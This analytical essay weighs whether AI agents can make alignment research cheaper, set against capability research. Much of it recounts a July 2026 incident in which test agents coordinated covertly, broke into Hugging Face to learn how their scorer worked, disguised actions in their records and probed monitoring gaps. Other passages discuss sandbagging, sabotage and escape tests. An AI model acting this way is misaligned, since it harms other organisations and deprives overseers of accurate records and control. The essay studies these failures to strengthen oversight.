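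People can use those tools to assess the process that produced a piece of research, as well as its content. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. If researchers had good evidence that an agent was honestly trying to do good work, they could trust results that they couldn't fully check.

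#### Generalisation from tasks people can check

One way to get such evidence is to see how an agent's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. Suppose people can check physics problems of levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3.

Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm the last step. In their example, an agent has to design a test of whether a model is honest. Researchers might train it on an easier task, predicting the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn to predict their results perfectly and still be unable to design a better test.

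Clymer's plan also depends on this kind of generalisation. In the comments on his post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. An AI trained on their verdicts would learn to exploit the flaws in them. Clymer's response is to train on tasks with known answers and take small steps, so that no agent ever has to judge a successor very different from itself. Another commenter replied that combining safe parts doesn't generally produce a safe whole. The commenter also said that an earlier experiment by the research organisation Ought, which split work among people who each had little time, had failed.

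Clymer said he had only meant his example to illustrate the idea. He agreed that the main problem for people to solve is making sure the first agents in the chain don't merely pretend to be aligned. Every later step depends on those agents being trustworthy.

#### Using AI to help people judge

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. An AI might break a big question into smaller ones, or two AIs might debate it while a person decides which has the better argument. Carlsmith doubts that this would let a crowd of untrained workers judge new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics. But an alignment MVP only has to match the best human experts, so the people judging it would start from a much better position than the crowd.

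Researchers can test these methods now. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and testing whether people who miss them do better with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments, in which non-experts judge work that an expert can already mark as right or wrong.

They still doubt that existing methods could produce a reliable OSA. Experts could disagree even about a smaller question, such as how much an experiment on one deliberately flawed model reveals about Agent N+1. The answers would also be probabilities with related errors, which methods such as debate have no good way to combine. One of their ideas is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, chosen so that another agent could predict the whole body's conclusions from them. People would then have much less to check and fewer hidden connections to consider.

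Another reason for hope is that companies have a commercial incentive to improve these methods, because they want AI to do other jobs that are hard to judge, such as biology research and business strategy. Carlsmith warns that the improvements could come too late if AI companies automate capability research first. One reader of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum copy of Leike's post, concluded that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems is about as important as people doing the research themselves, because delegating it could fail in many ways.

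### Benchmarks as an endpoint

A set of benchmark scores would be the possible endpoint for alignment research most like the genome project's quality standard. Developers could agree on a threshold, and outsiders could run the same tests. Anthropic notes that public benchmarks already exist for many failures.

Passing a benchmark would certify that a particular model had low failure rates on particular questions. That is useful, and cheap to repeat for each new model. It would not cover faults that nobody has listed, or behaviour that changes when a model recognises a test. A benchmark can therefore show that a developer has more work to do, but not that the work is finished. In Anthropic's August experiment, the best method for reducing deception did much better on the benchmarks than in a separate audit. OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, a list of the company's safety research, includes a study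 of how agents' behaviour differs between safety tests and real use.

### Formal proofs

A proof would give much stronger assurance about a narrower claim, and checking it with a proof assistant would cost almost nothing. If agents became good at writing such proofs, alignment research could get steadily cheaper, as DNA sequencing did.

But somebody first has to write down what to prove. "Agent N+1 will not scheme" is not a mathematical statement, and turning it into one would require definitions of objectives and concealment that match what people are worried about. If the definitions were bad, even a flawless proof would certify the wrong property. Carlsmith counts formalising ideas such as agency as conceptual research, the kind he finds hardest to evaluate.

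Proofs might still be useful when one generation certifies the next. Clymer imagines that agents could eventually develop "formally verified distillation", which would presumably prove that a successor keeps some property of the model it learned from. He expects this long after AI has made human researchers obsolete, which is too late to help people decide whether to trust the first agents.

### Safety cases

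Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case comes closest to what the certification plan needs because it can draw on benchmarks, proofs, audits and expert judgement. Bowkis and colleagues count it as one form of OSA.

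A safety case would certify one system for one use. A new model or a new use would need a new safety case, which could suit a plan that assesses every generation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, so someone still has to judge which risks are acceptable.

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on 29 September 2026, after its agents had caused several security incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what they recommend. Developers should:

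- remove opportunities for reward hacking from training and avoid rewarding it
- track how often models recognise tests, and set limits beyond which training can't continue
- test the barriers that keep a model away from the internet
- store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter
- monitor agents live and pause a run automatically if one misbehaves.

Outsiders could check much of this if a company gave them access. An inspector would find it easier to confirm that the records are tamper-proof than to confirm that a model is honest. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. They don't cover the use of a finished model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation.

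The guidelines also rely heavily on containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company says that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it depends on isolation and monitoring. A safety case could therefore succeed for a model whose alignment is doubtful, if the barriers around it were strong. That would be a reasonable basis for continuing an experiment, but it would not be enough for the certification plan, because containing an agent doesn't make its research correct.

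The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough but thought that following them fully would be far better than current practice. The same post reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wants international standards to provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". If companies still need to agree on what good evidence is, they don't yet have an endpoint that outsiders could check.

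A later proposal from OpenAI would replace a single end point with a series of limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, says that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed each set level of capability. The limits could move as confidence in alignment techniques grew. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the model. The company has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

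OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity measures capability, so it could show when a safety case was due but not whether the model was aligned. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses improvements in capability from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures also come from its own internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

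## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the tool as a hazard

The research agents in the earlier cases could waste money or mislead people, but they did little harm to anyone else. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training and testing that summer after their models gained access to other organisations' computers. Genome centres never had to switch off their sequencing machines for a comparable reason.

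### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. Each agent in the test has to exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks without all the safeguards it applies to its products. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

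Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck found they could leave messages for one another on an internal software service. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board by 13 July (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Of the tasks the agents discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

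The agents soon worked out how to produce a flag without solving the task. But they had read the paper that describes the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag, so they looked for ways to fool that check. One agent found working login details for Hugging Face on the internet, and others hoped that records of earlier test runs stored there would reveal how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. None of this raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how they had got the flag.

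Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. But more than 90% of the agents using the board during the attack quickly joined in, often after noting that it was outside their task.

Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research network, where a security alert exposed them on 19 July. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related fault in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI has monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI says the monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

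### What is known and what is inferred

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree on the main events, and Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The counts are estimates, but the investigators tested how complete their records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many of the transcripts had gaps, so they think they saw a little over 90% of what agents did there.

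The motive is less certain. Wijk and colleagues write that the attack "seemed" mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers. OpenAI gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online. Both accounts infer the motive from what the agents wrote, and both describe reward hacking. The difference matters for prevention because a developer could keep answers away from an agent that wants to copy them, but that wouldn't stop an agent that wants to find out how people check its work.

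Even less is known about the cause. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. It believes the communication began with training agents to work in teams. The outside investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded those questions. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

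Even the narrower investigation was expensive. In six days at OpenAI, the three investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 for each of about 1,300 transcripts, not counting salaries. They still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators took some time to notice.

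Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and nearly all the rest on an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they can't rule it out. They found that it often accepted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

### How a research agent differs from a sequencing machine

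A sequencing machine makes errors, but it has no aims and does not look for ways to fake a higher quality score when a laboratory demands one. An AI agent has aims at least in the limited sense that it keeps changing its actions to reach a result. Once the July agents had concluded that the scorer would read their records, they began working on ways to falsify them. In at least 96 transcripts, the agent disguised an action, although all the known cases were small trials. People who add a check to an agent's work therefore also have to consider how the agent will respond to it.

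A better sequencing machine is also no more dangerous to the laboratory that runs it than an older one. Someone could misuse the DNA data, but the machine would not do so by itself. The abilities that make research agents useful also made the July attack possible. Agents that worked unusually hard at their tasks drove most of it. They wrote code to exploit previously unknown flaws and divided the work among themselves. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a very long time. In April, Anthropic had given its nine research agents a forum and shared storage so that they could build on one another's work in the same way.

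OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same conflict in a model that works for long periods. Its persistence lets it solve hard, open-ended problems but also gives it more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused internal access to the model after it failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught.

Greater ability doesn't always lead to an attack. When OpenAI later gave its models the instructions and software that it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. Laboratories can therefore make a capable agent much safer, but they have to keep doing so as agents improve, which is an expense that genome centres didn't have.

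### How the companies' pauses ended

OpenAI and Anthropic both withdrew some of their own tools for a time:

| Company | What it paused | How the pause ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks in the summer | Some work resumed under new controls in August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models, in September | Both resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
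| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models | They had resumed by 31 August, with new rules |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, for several weeks | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still paused |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for concern in August: the break-in, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Anthropic was responding to incidents of its own. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in three cases Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly left with internet access.

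The companies disagreed about how far to go. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its own report were followed.

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that other agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

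To prepare to restart training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training with internet access blocked. The agents' hacking ability helped the company find weaknesses before other agents could exploit them, but such a search can't show that none remain.

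The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review by METR and Redwood earlier in the year had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

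The pauses could also interrupt alignment research, since the September one covered internal use of OpenAI's best models as well as training. OpenAI also quarantined the research model behind most of the July attack, so the outside investigators could not question the model they most needed to understand. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not question it either. But OpenAI moved staff to safety and alignment during the August pause, so people may have done more alignment research while the agents did less. Neither company seems to have published an estimate of the overall effect.

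Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new safeguards also add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, about eight months of progress would offset the increase. Separately, experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million in computing alone. Running five research agents for a full 48-hour search cost $960 in August, so $4 million would pay for the agents in more than 4,000 searches.

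### Monitoring and possible sabotage

OpenAI now requires monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing with tools. For models in Astra's class, the rule covers all use with tools. The July agents' behavior gives some support for this approach. They tried to disguise their actions but apparently not their reasoning, where they discussed cheating openly.

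OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to monitor, so future models may be less open. Developers can also damage this source of evidence by accident. Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its training runs had trained models on their own written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid because the models might learn to hide their real reasons. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to fix this.

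If people lose the ability to monitor research agents, sabotage will be harder to detect. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that corrupts its research from one that sandbags, meaning that it withholds good research it could have done. Someone might find the error in a corrupted result, but a sandbagging agent may hand in mediocre work that contains no errors and look as if it did its best. Sandbagging would also distort any record of what alignment research costs, because progress would look more expensive than it needed to be.

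There seems to be no published case of an AI agent sabotaging alignment research unless researchers had trained it to. The cheating in Anthropic's August experiment was aimed at higher scores, and the July agents wrote about fooling an automatic scorer, not people. But some of them learned to make their records show one action while they took another. An agent that wanted to sabotage research could use the same ability against anyone who relied on its records.

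### How capable a research agent needs to be

Laboratories could avoid much of this danger if weaker models were good enough for alignment research. Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher, has argued that useful alignment work may not require models so intelligent that they are bound to be misaligned or seek power. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. If he is right, AI will probably be able to do this research for some time before anyone loses control of it.

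GPT-5.6 Sol is a less encouraging example. Its agents took part in the July attack, but when Kirgis and colleagues gave it an open-ended research question, it had most of the same problems as Claude, whose papers the graders had rejected. This suggests that a model can be dangerous before it can reliably do good independent research. It doesn't refute Carlsmith, since breaking into a company falls far short of escaping human control altogether, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards.

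Using narrower tools can also limit the danger. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people should thoroughly understand a particular research bottleneck before automating it. His example is the thermometer, which is useful because people noticed that a single number could predict which of two objects would warm the other. A sequencing machine is a narrow tool in this sense. A language model that labels features comes close, since it only has to read excerpts and write a description.

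But giving a powerful agent a narrow task is different from using a narrow tool. Each ExploitGym agent had a very narrow task, and Anthropic lists a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal among the causes of its own incidents. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that a task can be solved before giving it to an agent, because agents often go beyond their instructions when a task is impossible. Researchers can't confirm in advance that an open alignment problem can be solved. They can restrict what an agent can access, but this may also restrict the research it can do.

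Incidents can also help alignment research by providing evidence. OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot". Cotra, giving her personal view in Planned Obsolescence, agrees but thinks it might be the last warning people get. Carlsmith argues that research agents would be valuable even if they never solved alignment, because they could produce evidence of how dangerous AI is.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic trained a Claude model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible, then tested it in simulations based partly on those incidents. The model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked other simulated systems. Neither the original model nor several commercially available Claude models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment points to a likely cause and lets researchers study the failure without endangering anyone, though Anthropic says that cheating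 during training is not the only cause of misalignment.

This evidence came only after real systems had been breached. In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking task with no permitted solution, but it still finds it hard to identify a model's most worrying behaviour before release.

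Sceptics argue that weaker models and narrow tools won't be enough because the hardest alignment problems need the strongest models. Nate Soares, who is pessimistic about alignment, holds this view, according to another researcher's summary that he did not review. He thinks solving alignment requires understanding how to control minds, and that any AI that understood this could do many dangerous things. Weaker models might help people write code or come up with ideas, but he doesn't think most of the difficulty lies there.

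Wentworth agrees that AI can't do the hard parts without creating serious risks, but he thinks the risk depends on how much of the problem people have already solved. He measures the help they need from AI in bits, where each bit doubles the chance of success. If people already have a 50% chance of solving alignment in time, they need one bit to reach 100%. If their chance is one in a million, they need about 20 bits, and he expects an AI that searches that hard for a solution to be much more dangerous. By this argument, human research makes automation safer, because the more people work out themselves, the less powerful their research agents need to be.

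## Whether capability research gains more: the laboratories' own records

Alignment research could get cheaper every year and still fall behind capability research, because the same agents speed up both and more capable models may need more safety work. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for alignment research.

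### A falling price and a growing job

A simple formula shows when falling prices would be enough. Like the earlier cost formula, it is an original illustration with invented figures. Suppose the cost of a unit of safety work halves every *h* months, while the number of units people need doubles every *g* months. After *t* months, the total cost will have changed by a factor of:

2^(*t*/*g* − *t*/*h*)

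In the Human Genome Project *g* was infinite, because the amount of DNA stayed fixed. If *h* is 6, a unit of safety work becomes 16 times cheaper in 24 months. The total then depends on *g*:

| The work needed doubles every | Units needed after 24 months | Total cost after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Never | The same number | One-sixteenth |
| 12 months | 4 times as many | A quarter |
| 6 months | 16 times as many | The same |
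| 4 months | 64 times as many | 4 times as much |

Nobody has measured *h* or *g*. According to Epoch AI's figures, the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score halves about every three months, but *h* must be longer than that if people still have to check the results. Estimating *g* is even harder because safety work has no agreed unit.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. If the need for safety work grew in proportion, *g* would be 4. But a model that can work for twice as long doesn't necessarily need twice as much alignment research. It might need hardly any more, or it might gain a new ability, such as skilled hacking, that requires a lot of new work at once.

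### Anthropic's measures of its own progress

The most dramatic figure comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it doesn't represent a real-world training speed-up. The test also suits agents well because it has a fixed goal and an automatic score.

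Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without regard to quality.

Anthropic later introduced an index of how far it has automated its research and development. The index runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for work that AI does with no person in the loop. At level 4, AI "leads", which means it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. No area that Anthropic measured had reached level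 5.

These percentages show who does the work, not how fast the company's models improve. That pace might hardly change if people still do the slowest steps. Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because engineers now produce so much code.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in a research session. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would do instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

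Surveys of staff are even weaker evidence. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. An outside review by METR (2026) criticised the company's summary of an earlier staff survey for counting a missing answer as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample.

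### The outside estimate of November 2026

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports the main finding, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

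METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. The new rate is 1.9 times the old one, an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level. This is slightly less than a doubling, but the margins of error are easily wide enough to include one.

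Researchers disagree about how to describe this result. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to know by how much, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against that policy.

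The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR also warns that the acceleration could grow as AI takes over more of the research. It sees no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that conclusion.

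Outsiders can't check much of this. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. McCandlish defends the cuts, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The investigators reached their own conclusions, but their data came from Anthropic and cover only that company.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

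By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage were using more than $7,000. An eight-hour day of human work would cost $1,200 at $150 an hour, the rate in Anthropic's August experiment.

These figures measure what goes into research, and OpenAI's evidence about the results is more mixed. Agents succeeded more often as the year went on, but over half of their successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had much more computing power than before. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its individual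 measures suggest, and doesn't estimate how much faster its models are improving.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

If each new model speeds up the work on the next one, *g* could keep getting shorter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would speed up even if a company added no more researchers or computing power. Their calculation follows a gain in capability around a loop:

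1. A model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes AI research more productive by some percentage, *x*.
2. Each 1% of extra research effort eventually makes training about 1% more efficient, so the same computing power achieves more.
3. Each 1% of extra efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the next model's score.

The loop sustains itself if the first point leads to at least one more, which requires 0.065 × *x* to be at least 1, so *x* must be at least about 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *x* has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, each point would lead to only about 0.6 of another, and the acceleration would fade without more people or computing power. They add that *x* seems to be rising.

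This is consistent with METR's finding. AI can double the speed of research without making the acceleration self-sustaining, and Anthropic has not held its other resources fixed.

The estimate is rough. Its second step assumes that research effort and training efficiency have both tripled each year. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster. If efficiency has not kept up, each bit of effort achieves less and the threshold is higher than 15%. Two of the researchers behind the estimate, both at METR, called the calculation "very loose" in a July note (METR, 2026) and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

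Even a strong loop may speed up progress only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with the parts of model development that are easy to verify, such as making a trained model run faster. Once those parts are very efficient, the others limit progress. Capability research would then slow down for much the same reason that alignment research may, though feedback is generally easier to get in capability research.

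### How much of the work goes to safety

The formula also depends on how much safety work gets done. Anthropic has published one relevant measure, the share of its AI R&D computing power that goes to safety work. According to Raj, that share was about 6% in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, or roughly one unit of computing for safety to every 16 for everything else. For AI-driven R&D, the share was about 12%, or roughly one to seven.

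The higher share in AI-driven work is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that Anthropic doesn't reserve its agents for capability research. But one week of data can't show whether either share is rising. The definition of safety work also matters, because monitoring agents is different from discovering how to align them. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same figures as computing for "safety monitoring".

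Computing power is also a poor measure of effort. Anthropic points out that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing as training a frontier model, so 6% of the computing could support far more than 6% of the researchers. It could also support fewer, and outsiders cannot tell which.

No laboratory seems to have published how its research labour, human or AI, divides between safety and capability. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases, such as designing, building and analysing, but these phases don't separate safety work from capability work. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what laboratories spend on running AI for research of any kind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and proposes measures that companies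 could track. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

Knowing the split would not be enough to tell which side is gaining, because someone would also have to measure what the safety work achieved. METR could compare Anthropic's models over time because they had all been tested on similar benchmarks, but alignment research has no similar index.

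Anthropic has counts for one kind of safety work, monitoring the AI agents it uses internally. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any time in August. An automatic monitor checked all their actions and blocked about one in 47,000. Anthropic's monitoring also flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person. This work grows in proportion to the use of agents, so twice as many agents would produce twice as many transcripts to examine if nothing else changed. Anthropic copes by having AI do nearly all of the work.

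### If the same tools help both sides

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. If so, the same agents could speed up both kinds of research, and alignment wouldn't have to fall behind.

If agents make both processes twice as fast, *g* and *h* both halve, and the exponent in the formula doubles. Over 24 months, a total cost that would have fallen to a quarter falls to one-sixteenth, and one that would have risen fourfold rises 16-fold. So an equal speed-up doesn't change whether the total cost rises or falls, but it gives people less time to respond if safety is falling behind.

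Agents are unlikely to speed up capability and alignment research equally, because the gain depends on how much of the work they can do. Suppose they make some steps ten times faster and leave the rest unchanged. If they can help with 80% of capability research but only half of alignment research, because people have to judge the rest, capability research gets 3.6 times faster and alignment research 1.8 times faster.

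Alignment research could instead gain more from cheap agents than capability research does, if it depends more on thinking than on computing. Capability researchers need to run large experiments, and cheap agents can't make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic's remark about safety research and computing power fits this argument. But long tests of frontier models are expensive too, so the argument applies best to alignment work that researchers can do on small models or on paper.

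OpenAI doesn't treat the outcome as settled. It says it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

### Directing AI labour to safety on purpose

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI helps to make AI more capable and another in which AI helps people make it safe. The safety loop includes alignment research, better ways to measure risk, and better ways to hold back dangerous development. He doesn't expect the two loops to balance on their own, so he wants people to put AI labour into the safety loop deliberately, a strategy he calls "AI for AI safety".

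He thinks the best time to do this is when AI is capable enough to help a great deal but not yet able to overpower humanity. Restraint on capabilities would make that period longer, which is partly why he includes it in the safety loop.

Critics doubt that companies will choose to switch AI workers from capabilities to alignment. They argue that companies already assign most of the employees who could work on alignment to capabilities, and would probably use AI workers the same way. They add that a company in the lead will always have a rival a few months behind, and therefore a reason to put off the switch. Anthropic's 6% doesn't prove the critics right, for the reasons above, but it isn't evidence that the switch has begun.

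The share of AI labour that a company gives to alignment may not need to rise. If the share stays at 5%, the amount of alignment work will still grow as the company's agents get better and more numerous. Whether it grows fast enough depends on *g* and *h*, which the share doesn't directly change.

Giving safety a larger share of the research budget would help for a while. In the worst case in the earlier table, the total cost quadruples every 24 months. If the budget stayed the same size, a company could cover the first 24 months by raising safety's share from 6% to 24%, but covering the next 24 would take 96%. The true position is less extreme, because real budgets are growing and moving staff away from capabilities would also slow the growth of the problem. Still, a company that wanted to rely on a larger share would need to know how fast the work was growing.

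### What a slowdown would change

The other remedy is to slow capability research, which would lengthen *g*. In June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research could keep up. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but thought a pause by one company would achieve much less. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees from all the major Western AI laboratories have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress.

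According to Ghaffary, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that AI companies would pace their work safely on their own, and President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax". During this debate, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate.

The benefit of a slowdown depends on which research it slows. Suppose that *h* is 6 months and *g* is 4, so the total cost would quadruple in 24 months. If a slowdown lengthened *g* to 8 but didn't change *h*, the total cost would halve instead. But alignment researchers rely on better agents to lower their own costs, so a slowdown might also lengthen *h*. If *h* doubled to 12, the total cost would still double. Slowing everything would postpone the problem, and people might use the extra time well. To reverse the trend, a slowdown would have to slow capability research more than alignment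 research.

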